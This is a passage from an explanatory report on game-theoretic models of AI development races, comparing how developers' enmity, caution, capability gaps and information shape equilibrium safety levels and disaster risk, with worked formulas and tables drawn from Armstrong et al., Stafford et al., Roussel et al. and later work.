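# AI race models when actors differ in values and in competence

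## What does the standard race model assume about the actors?

AI race models are mathematical models of competition between developers of advanced artificial intelligence. They use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The developers, usually companies or states, want to finish first, but they also want to avoid a disaster that would hurt everyone, themselves included. Precautions lower the chance of disaster but take time and money, so a developer that adds more of them is more likely to lose. Researchers use the models to study how much safety competitors give up because of this safety-speed tradeoff.

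Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced this tradeoff in November 2026, when it put off its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The delay would hardly be a sacrifice if Anthropic had no rivals. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may delay the model further if safety work still falls short in January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial".

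Much of the formal work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Its model can be solved with a few lines of algebra, partly because the teams are nearly identical. They differ in how fast they can build AI and, as a result, in how careful they choose to be, but not in what they want, how good they are at safety, or how well they understand the race. Real competitors plausibly differ in all of these ways, so it matters which of the paper's conclusions depend on the teams being so similar.

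### The rules

Suppose n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a **capability** c: how fast it can build the technology at a given level of precaution. Chance sets each team's capability separately, and every value between 0 and some maximum µ is equally likely. Each team then picks a **safety level** s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

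and the team with the highest score wins.

The safety level is both the speed a team gives up and the probability that its system, if it wins, causes no **disaster**, the shared bad outcome that precautions are meant to prevent. Only the winner's safety level affects the probability of disaster. If one team has capability 1.2 and safety 0.9, and its rival has capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, their scores (capability minus safety) are 0.3 and 0.4. The rival wins despite being less capable and less careful, and the probability of disaster is 0.6.

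Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting. If µ is 10, most teams are so far apart in capability that skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins, whereas if µ is 0.1, skimping largely determines the winner. Capability here includes luck, and *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the book's description of it as a team's "raw ability and luck".

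Commenting in the guide, Miles Brundage also questions subtracting safety from capability. He points out that the two may help each other, for instance if customers reward careful firms or if useful systems need long cooperation with people. Where that holds, the minus sign in c − s is wrong and there is much less of a race to worry about. The minus sign does look right in the case of the Anthropic delay.

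A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system is safe, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The number e, called **enmity**, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely instead of it. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

Under these payoffs, enmity (e) is the largest risk of disaster a team would accept in order to win instead of a perfectly safe rival. The rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to the team, and its own win with a risk of disaster r is worth 1 − r, so it prefers its own win as long as r is below e. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who would run a 10% risk to keep a safe rival from winning has an enmity of at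 least 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues plot much higher values, 0.5 and 1.

Teams in this race take precautions because a disaster would make winning worth nothing to them. A team that wins with s = 0 is certain to cause one. Each team therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it wins.

To predict what the teams do, Armstrong and colleagues look for an **equilibrium**, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. (Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, or a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when players know their own situation but not their rivals'.) Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach one by reducing their safety a little at a time in response to each other, until no team gains from another cut. OpenAI's revised safety framework of April 2025 allows a similar response, in which the company may adjust its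 requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including first confirming that the risks had really changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. Critics still singled out the clause, Fortune (2025) reported.

### How much safety teams choose

The answer depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solve three versions.

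In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Since the teams have nothing to distinguish them, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

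Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is se. So the cut gains the team εse/µ. It also costs something, since in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the prize is now riskier by ε. The cost is ε/n. In equilibrium gain and cost balance, which gives

s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

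More rivals and more enmity lower safety. A larger µ raises it, because a cut then buys less.

In the **private information** case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. In later models, a team's **type** means its fixed characteristics, such as capability, which other teams may be unable to observe. A team's safety can now depend on its type, so the solution is a function s(x) rather than a single number.

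A team of capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have lower capability, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). That is the cost side of a small cut: the chance that the team would have won anyway. On the gain side, a cut moves the team past rivals whose scores lie just above its own, and how many it passes depends on how tightly the scores are packed. Setting the two equal and simplifying leaves

x(1 − s′) = e(n − 1)s

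where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line through zero solves this:

s(x) = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), or 1 once x reaches 1 + e(n − 1).

Strong teams are careful because they expect to win and will have to live with the prize. Weak teams gamble.

**Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability. The contest then comes down to the top two teams, the **leader** with the higher capability and the **laggard** with the lower, and the gap Δ between them. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard must go below s − Δ. If it does so by a hair, it wins a prize worth about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the laggard gets (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when the two are equal, which happens at

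s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if the gap is at least e.

With a gap (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 and still win. If it chose 0.7, the laggard could win at just under 0.4, which beats the 0.35 it would get from losing. The leader knows this, so it stays at 0.6 and wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive the laggard's safety level, (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.3 in this example. The laggard is always less careful than the leader, and it takes no precautions when e = 1.

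Safety that grows with the lead has a present-day counterpart in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under the policy, the company would also consider pausing in other circumstances, but its firm commitment depends on the lead, as safety does in the public-information race.

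### How likely disaster is

The risk of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, averaged over all possible random draws of capability. In the table, K stands for 1 + e(n − 1).

| What teams know | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0, for µ ≥ en |
| Their own | 1 − µn/((n + 1)K), for µ < K | K^n/((n + 1)µ^n), for µ ≥ K |
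| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n), for µ ≥ e |

In every row, risk falls as µ rises, and it approaches certainty as µ approaches 0. Armstrong and colleagues do not think anyone can do much to change µ, because it depends largely on the technology. They suggest that, at best, one could steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

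Putting numbers into the formulas gives the following risks.

| Setting | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The top row shows two bitter rivals. With no information, both choose safety of 1.5/2 = 0.75, so disaster occurs a quarter of the time. With private information, each chooses safety equal to half its own capability. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5. With public information, the winner's safety equals the gap in capability, which also averages 0.5, but safety is capped at 1, so any lead beyond 1 adds no safety. This cap accounts for the entire extra 0.02 in risk. At e = 1, private and public information are equally dangerous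 for any µ up to 1 and differ only above it.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that information makes the race more dangerous, rests on comparisons like these. In the model, ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public information, but which kind of information is more dangerous depends on the parameter values. In the third row, where enmity drops to 0.5, the order changes, with public information carrying a risk of 0.42 against 0.56 for private. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the order also depends on how much luck affects the race.

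The switch follows from the formulas for safety, s, in which reducing enmity, e, helps much more under public information than under private information. Under public information, safety is Δ/e, so halving enmity doubles it, up to the limit of 1. Under private information with two teams, safety is x/(1 + e), so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 only reduces the divisor from 2 to 1.5.

With two teams, µ = 1 and a lower enmity of e = 0.1 (the official who would run a 10% risk), the public risk is 0.10, but the private risk is still 0.39. The private risk stays high even though the teams barely mind losing because, at low enmity, the equilibrium scores of strong and weak teams bunch together, so a tiny cut in safety lets a team overtake many possible rivals. The team gains little by winning, but the extra risk it takes to improve its chances matters even less to it. At exactly e = 0 the problem can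 disappear, since nobody gains from winning and full safety by every team is an equilibrium. This jump at the end of the range is a reason to treat the result with some suspicion.

At high µ, public information becomes more dangerous again. With two teams and e = 0.5, this happens once µ passes about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information only weak teams take risks, so a risky winner requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/µ^n for n teams. Under public information, a risky winner requires only that the top two teams be close, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/µ. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 0.013 under private information and 0.097 under public information.

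The rows for five teams show that, with no information or public information, extra teams make the race more dangerous, except where µ is so high that teams with no information take no risk anyway. In the friendlier setting, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster with no information from zero to 60%, even though no team's attitude has changed. With private information, extra teams increase the risk at low µ, as in the table, but reduce it at high µ. With e = 0.5, the curves for two and five teams cross at a µ of about 3.8, and at µ = 5 the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls at high µ again because only weak teams gamble, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

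Armstrong and colleagues conclude that groups should merge. They think splitting teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and the divided teams would then have to forget one another's capabilities. To lower enmity, they suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, running joint projects and agreeing on common aims. In the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), they say the usefulness of this work depends on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis".

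### What the teams have in common

The model's most visible simplification is that a single number, e, describes every team's enmity toward every other. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams, but they don't model this. Emery-Xu and colleagues are among those who later relaxed the assumption. The 2013 paper also excludes values of e above 1, which would describe teams that hate each other so much that they prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The reasoning behind s = Δ/e assumes that the laggard never wants a disaster, but if e were above 1, the laggard would gain from a disaster that stopped a safe leader.

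The model also assumes that every team gets 0 from a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reuse the model to study profit-sharing pledges in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, and they point out that the disaster does not have to be the end of humanity. It could be an accident that leads governments to ban the technology outright, which would wipe out every firm's prize. The model excludes disasters that ruin one competitor but only inconvenience another.

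The model also uses s to set both how much speed a team gives up for precaution and how safe its system is. Every team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of precaution and gets the same protection in return, so no team is better at safety than any other. The model also assumes that teams judge their own safety correctly, so a team that chooses 0.8 knows that its system is 80% safe.

The standard model assumes that teams may lack information but have no false beliefs. Even in the no-information race, they know n, µ and e, know how capabilities are distributed, and correctly predict how the others will reason. No team overrates a rival or mistakes a cautious competitor for a reckless one. The model also has no need for **trust**, the probability that an actor assigns to its rival being of a type that would stop if others did, because all the teams have the same values and know that they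 do.

Two further assumptions concern the race more than the racers. The highest score wins for certain, however thin the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a probability. With two actors whose scores are k1 and k2, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k1)/(exp(m·k1) + exp(m·k2))

where m is **decisiveness**, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time when m is 6 and over 99% of the time when m is 50. The 2013 model is the limit in which m grows without bound. Corner-cutting never pays better than it does there, since the last sliver of speed can decide everything, and for two of the three information conditions Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with m whenever there is any risk.

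The other assumption is that losers do no damage, however careless they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on this literature but drops that assumption. In its model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to win, and it can happen before anyone has finished. Gan assumes that three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would stretch this to 69 months. Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. As in the 2013 model, labs race because each gains from arriving early, but here they also race because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

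### Values and competence

To say that two developers have "different values" can mean at least three things, and the model has room for only one number.

Actors may differ in caution (the weight they put on avoiding disaster compared with winning), enmity (how much they hate losing to a rival), or goals (what they would do with the technology after winning). These differences are easy to confuse because they often occur together. If a government expects its rival to use AI for conquest, the rival's goals give it a reason to hate losing. But a company may hate losing to a competitor with exactly the same plans because it wants the profits for itself. Fearing disaster also doesn't necessarily make an actor less hostile to its rivals.

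Caution and enmity are in fact tangled together inside e. A small extension worked here makes this exact. Let an actor value its own safe win at W, a rival's safe win at L, and a disaster at −D. Rescaling these so that winning is worth 1 and disaster 0, as the model does, gives

e = (W − L)/(W + D).

Fixing W at 1 and L at 0 holds the actor's feelings about losing constant. Then e is 1 if disaster is no worse than losing (D = 0), 0.5 if disaster is as bad as winning is good (D = 1), and 0.1 if D = 9. The actor does not become friendlier as D rises. It only comes to see disaster as worse, but in the model this lowers enmity. A drop in e from 1 to 0.5 could therefore describe either rivals who have reconciled or enemies who have come to fear disaster more.

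The distinction doesn't affect predictions of behaviour in this particular race, but it matters a good deal for changing behaviour, because sharing the benefits of AI would narrow W − L, while evidence about how bad a disaster would be affects D.

The model includes the actors' goals only so far as they explain why enmity (e) is high or low. Its measure of a bad result is the probability of disaster, so a safe win by a team that would share the technology counts the same as a safe win by a team that would use it to rule the rest. Bova and colleagues show one way to account for how the winner uses the prize. In their version, the winner gives away a fraction of it, and a separate parameter measures how the competitors feel about the causes that receive it. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half the prize, and firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then works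 as if it were 0.625, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8 because of what its rival would do with half the prize, even though its opinion of the rival is unchanged.

"Competence" also has two parts. Capability is how fast an actor can develop AI, and **safety competence** is how much an actor reduces the risk of disaster with a given amount of precaution. The standard model assumes that the same amount of precaution reduces risk equally for every actor. In practice, two labs might each spend six weeks on precautions, and one might make its system far safer while the other mostly produces paperwork.

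Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on what its developers choose to do, which is also the idea behind making s a choice. He writes that keeping a model under control depends on how carefully developers train it, whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong, and how well they can see what is going on inside it. Care and willingness fit reasonably well into s, but seeing inside the model is a skill, which a lab may lack even if it badly wants it. Such a lab could set s at 0.9, accept the full loss of speed, and still release a dangerous model.

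## What changes when only capability differs?

In the public-information race, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, so close races are more dangerous. This result assumes that the laggard always loses and that losers do no harm. If a laggard can sometimes win, or can cause a disaster without winning, an uneven race may be more dangerous than a close one.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when this happens for two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. They labelled the draft preliminary, so details may change, but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published an abstract with the main results.

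### Deploying now or learning first

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of every period it moves up a level with probability α. An uneven race starts with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, but the laggard may catch up by luck. In each period both states choose whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only the weaker version, and understands it poorly. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

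A "version" includes how a state uses the technology. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more certain but also made accidental nuclear war more likely.

Before level 3, deploying leads to victory, to disaster, or to nothing, in which case the race goes on. Three probabilities matter most:

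- δ0 is the risk of disaster when a state deploys the strongest version it can build.
- δ1, which is smaller, is the risk when a state at level 2 deploys the weaker version.
- x is the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race, in victory or disaster.

The leader therefore wins with probability x − δ1 when it tries the weaker version, and the laggard with probability x − δ0. If both states deploy, the state with the stronger version tries first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally strong. Winning is worth 0, losing to a safe rival is worth −e, where e is enmity, and disaster is worth −1. Adding 1 to each payoff gives the payoffs of the 2013 model, so e means the same thing in both models.

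Suppose the two states are tied at level 2. If both wait until one of them masters the technology, each loses half the time and expects −e/2. Deploying the weaker version now ends the race with probability x, which spares the state that expected loss, but it adds a disaster risk of δ1. The state gains xe/2 and pays δ1, so it waits as long as

ex ≤ 2δ1.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the other parameters, nobody takes any risk below this line, whether the race is close or uneven. When there are several equilibria, they analyze the safest one, so their results describe rivals who coordinate as well as they can.

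### When the uneven race is worse

Above that line, the laggard waits if enmity is moderate or the weaker version rarely works. The leader either waits too or deploys the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version and the risk rises. A close race is then more dangerous than an uneven one, as in the 2013 model.

If enmity is high and the weaker version works fairly often, the laggard deploys a technology it barely understands, at a risk of δ0, because otherwise it will probably lose. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally strong version at the lower risk δ1, so a close race is safer.

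The risks below are calculated here from the model's rules. The first two rows use parameter values from the paper's own map of close and uneven races, with α = 1%, δ0 = 11%, δ1 = 1% and x = 14%. In the third row learning is much faster, with α = 25%, δ0 = 22%, δ1 = 5% and x = 50%. (The strongest version at level 2 ends the race 25% of the time in the slow setting and 95% in the fast one.)

| Learning | Enmity | Risk when uneven | Risk when tied |
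|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Slow | 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |
| Fast | 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.7% |

With slow learning and enmity of 0.5, the capability gap hardly matters. The laggard waits, and one state nearly always ends the race with the weaker version before either learns enough to do better. Once enmity passes about 0.8, the laggard gambles, and the uneven race becomes six times as dangerous as the tied one. With fast learning and low enmity, neither state deploys while the race is uneven. In 57% of cases, the leader masters the technology before the laggard catches up. The other cases account for all of the 3.7% risk.

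A laggard has to be fairly capable to be dangerous in this way. If x is too low, it won't gamble at any level of enmity, because it would run the full risk of disaster for almost no chance of winning. The leader may also respond to a capable laggard by deploying a riskier version, to end the race before the laggard ruins both of them. People also seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), lagging participants chose the unsafe option more often.

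Outsiders could therefore lower the risk either by helping a desperate laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model more enmity never makes the race safer. Their main results also hold when a disaster mostly harms the state that caused it, and when more than two states race. With three states, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader.

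However, the gap in this model also includes something closer to safety competence, because knowledge both makes a state faster and lets it deploy the same weaker version at a lower risk. To separate the two effects, we recalculated the middle row of the table, giving the laggard the leader's 1% risk for the weaker version. The laggard still gambles, but the risk in the uneven race falls from 41% to 7%, about the same as in a tie. Nearly all of the extra danger therefore came from the laggard's poor grasp of safety rather than its slower speed.

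### How safer technology can raise the risk

People sometimes take more risks when safety improves, which researchers call **risk compensation**. In this model, making the strongest version safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or used the weaker one. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* is based on a similar scenario, in which a breakthrough lets developers align many AI systems, but not all, with little loss of performance.

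For an uneven race with fast learning, Stafford and colleagues plot total risk against δ0, the risk of the strongest version a state can build. The figures here come from solving the model with their parameter values.

| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | Total risk, e = 0.3 | Total risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

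Suppose enmity is 0.3 and safety researchers cut δ0 from 22% to 16%. At 22%, both states wait while the race is uneven, and the total risk is 3.7%. At 18%, the leader deploys the weaker version, and both states would use their strongest versions if the laggard caught up. At 16%, both immediately deploy the strongest version they have, and the total risk is more than four times what it was at 22%. Further progress reduces the risk, but never back to 3.7%, because in this example the strongest version always carries a risk of more than 5%.

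When enmity is 0.6, the same research lowers the total risk from 24% to 17%, because both states already deploy their strongest versions at 22% and have no restraint left to lose. Low enmity is still never worse than high enmity in the table, but it makes partial progress on safety more likely to backfire, since friendlier rivals were holding back to begin with.

Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a possible real case, saying that major military powers have avoided them for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial safety improvement might persuade governments to field them while serious risks remain. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results cut the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer. The jumps in the table are sudden partly because the model has only a few versions to choose from. With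 many versions in between, states would probably shift towards stronger ones gradually, and it would be harder to tell when a safety result was about to backfire.

### Pause or race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is about a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work. Critics say a moratorium would go against each state's self-interest, since whoever paused would fall behind. Roussel and colleagues test this with two states, each of which either pauses (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85), so a racing state that wins causes a disaster 15% of the time. They chose 15% as an estimate of the tail risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

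A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing to a safe winner, and −C if there is a disaster. W is the winner's advantage and C the cost of disaster. If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the gap in capability and σ measures how much luck matters. This is the contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with decisiveness equal to 1/σ. Racing against a state that pauses adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to the racer's score. Roussel and colleagues define the boost from racing as

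B = (1 − s)/σ

which multiplies the racer's odds of winning by exp(B). When σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races against an equally capable state that pauses wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

Four thresholds come out of the algebra, but two are enough to tell what happens at the settings used here. The laggard will keep to a pause that the leader is also keeping if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1

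and the leader will pause even if the laggard races when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

If C passes both states' thresholds, both pause, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. If it passes neither, both race, which they call Preemption. If it passes only the laggard's threshold, as in the Trust world, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. If it passes only the leader's threshold, as in the Subversion world, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

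Here is one point in each world, worked out with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| World | Gap (Δ) | Cost of disaster (C) | Laggard's threshold | Leader's threshold | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 0 | 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 15% |
| Trust | 0 | 4 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 0 or 15% |
| Safe Harmony | 0 | 10 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 0 |
| Subversion | 0.2 | 2 | 3.56 | 1.35 | 5.7% |

At the Preemption point, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state, but a state that races while the other pauses gets 0.57. Both therefore race and get 0.275 each. Raising the cost of disaster to 4 cuts the payoff from breaking a joint pause to 0.20, so the pause can hold. But a state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because racing gives it −0.18 and pausing gives it −0.31. At a cost of 10, pausing is slightly better even when the rival races (−1.04 versus −1.08).

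At the Subversion point, the leader does better by pausing (0.51) than by racing (0.45), even though it knows the laggard will race. The laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing. It wins 38% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in disaster, so the chance of a laggard win that ends in disaster is 5.7%.

When only the capability gap changes, the pattern is less simple than in the 2013 model. With C = 2, states of nearly equal capability are in the Trust world and can sustain a joint pause. The pause breaks down at a gap of about 0.03, because the laggard no longer has an even chance of winning if both states keep to it. Both then race until the gap reaches about 0.17, when the leader becomes confident enough to pause alone. By a gap of 0.4, the risk of disaster is down to about 1%. A tied race is therefore the safest if the states trust each other, but otherwise it is as dangerous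 as a slightly uneven one. With C = 1, there is no joint pause, and a wider gap never raises the risk.

Pausing is easier when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If σ is 0.2, two equal states can hold a joint pause once C reaches 0.76, instead of 1.59. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 has a similar effect, reducing the threshold to 0.81. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in their equations, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

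For the same reason, when both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and gets the full prize. The model therefore compares careful with hasty development, and is of little use for evaluating an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence.

The Trust and Subversion worlds arise because states must choose between two fixed levels of safety. Roussel and colleagues say these worlds arise partly because disaster can be worse than losing in their model, but the 2013 model already allows this whenever e is below 1. The same rescaling as before turns W and C into a single enmity, W/(1 + C). Two equal states race if this number is above about 0.39 and pause if it is below about 0.10. In between, the outcome depends on trust.

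Risk compensation also appears in another calculation made for this report. Suppose the states are equal, W = 1 and C = 2, so a joint pause can hold. If racing becomes safer, with s rising from 0.85 to 0.95, the laggard's threshold rises to 2.93 and both states race. At best, the risk rises from zero to 5%. With higher enmity (C = 1), they race in either case, and the same improvement cuts the risk from 15% to 5%.

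### Who gives way first?

When the capability gap is clear and enmity is moderate, the two models make nearly opposite predictions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard waits while the leader may deploy the weaker version. In the four-worlds model, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The two models reach different results mainly because they differ on who can cause a disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model only the winner can, so a laggard that will almost certainly lose runs almost no risk by cutting corners. It may go on racing, but it does little damage. In Stafford and colleagues' model any attempt to deploy can go wrong, even one with little chance of success, so a hopeless laggard has good reason to wait. The leader also gives up more by waiting in their model because its rival gets time to catch up, whereas the pausing leader in the Subversion example still wins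 62% of the time.

Which assumption fits better depends on the type of disaster. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, as in some fears about losing control of superintelligence, a trailing developer's carelessness matters little until it takes the lead. If a weaker system could start a war or help someone spread a pathogen, that carelessness is dangerous even while the developer is behind.

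Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that only the frontier is dangerous. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. In their "pacing" equilibrium, the leader again gives way. The laggard always develops at full speed, while the leader, if it isn't too far above the threshold, slows or stops until its rival catches up. Both then keep to a safe pace together.

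The leader lets the laggard catch up only because it expects the laggard to slow down afterward. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead, at the safety threshold, against a rival that will race forever. Slowing down until the rival catches up earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and racing immediately earns 0.3448, so it races. Fudenberg and Koh find that both kinds of equilibrium can exist at intermediate levels of danger. At low levels, only the racing equilibrium exists, because the danger is too small to be worth slowing down for.

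A lead also gives a state time to react if its rival breaks a joint pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader stops, the laggard loses that source as the gap closes and needs 12 months to catch up. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from secretly breaking a pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a pause is easier to enforce between unequal states. In the four-worlds model, by contrast, equals will agree to a joint pause when the potential disaster is less severe than it would have to be for unequal states. The states in that model choose once and cannot cheat in secret, so time to respond doesn't help them.

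## Whose values set the level of risk?

Most of the models so far give every competitor the same values. If instead one lab would hate to lose and the other would hardly mind, the risk in the baseline race depends only on the laggard's attitude. In a more recent model by the economist Mattias Polborn, it depends only on the attitude of the actor that most wants to win.

Newer papers often avoid the question. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a race between two identical players and leaves unequal losses from a disaster to future research.

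### When only the laggard's values count

This section extends the public-information race, in which both actors know each other's capability, by giving each actor its own enmity e and its own **disaster loss** d. The payoffs are the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that a disaster is worth −d instead of 0. An actor with a higher d is more cautious, meaning it will accept less risk to win.

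Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. In the 2013 model, the laggard competes when s is more than Δ/e. Rescaling the payoffs as before, so that a disaster is worth 0 again, turns the laggard's enmity into e/(1 + d). It therefore competes when

s > Δ(1 + d)/e

where e and d are the laggard's.

In the safest equilibrium, the leader chooses that level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The laggard's safety is Δ lower. If the leader added precautions, it would lose to a less careful rival, and if it dropped some, it would only make its own victory more dangerous. Neither change appeals to the leader, whether it hates losing or barely minds, so its own e and d don't affect the level it chooses.

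With a capability gap of 0.2, the formula gives the following risks.

| Laggard's enmity (e) | Laggard's disaster loss (d) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The risk therefore depends on which of the two labs is ahead. If the lab with enmity 0.9 leads and the lab with enmity 0.3 trails, the risk is 0.33. If they swap places, it is 0.78. In the second case, persuading the trailing lab that a disaster would be worse than it thought (raising d from 0 to 1) lowers the risk to 0.56, but persuading the leader of the same thing has no effect.

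Averaging the two labs' enmity also gives the wrong answer when nobody knows who will lead. If µ is 1 and d is 0, the risk averaged over all possible capabilities is e − e²/3, where e is the enmity of whichever lab ends up behind. Two labs with enmity 0.5 face a risk of 42%. A lab with 0.1 and a lab with 0.9 have the same average enmity but face a risk of 36%, because each extra bit of enmity adds less risk than the one before.

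There are also riskier equilibria. A laggard that is sure to lose is no worse off for being careless, so it may as well choose a safety level of 0. The leader must then lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk is 0.8 whatever anyone's values are. Every level of leader safety between 0.2 and the one in the table is an equilibrium for some choice by the laggard. The safest is still a sensible one to study, because even a little luck in the race favours it. A laggard that might win has a reason to care about its own safety. In the race with decisiveness (m) of 500, leader enmity of 0.3 and laggard enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety is 0.21, close to the 0.22 in the table.

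Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, but here it would add no risk. The leader has no need to drop its safety level below 0.2, even though the formula gives 0.1 when d = 0 and enmity is 2. At 0.2, the laggard would already need a safety level below zero to overtake it. The risk therefore stops rising at 0.8, when enmity reaches 1 (or 1 + d, for a laggard with a disaster loss). This limit on risk is reassuring only if losers can do no damage.

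### If one actor commits first

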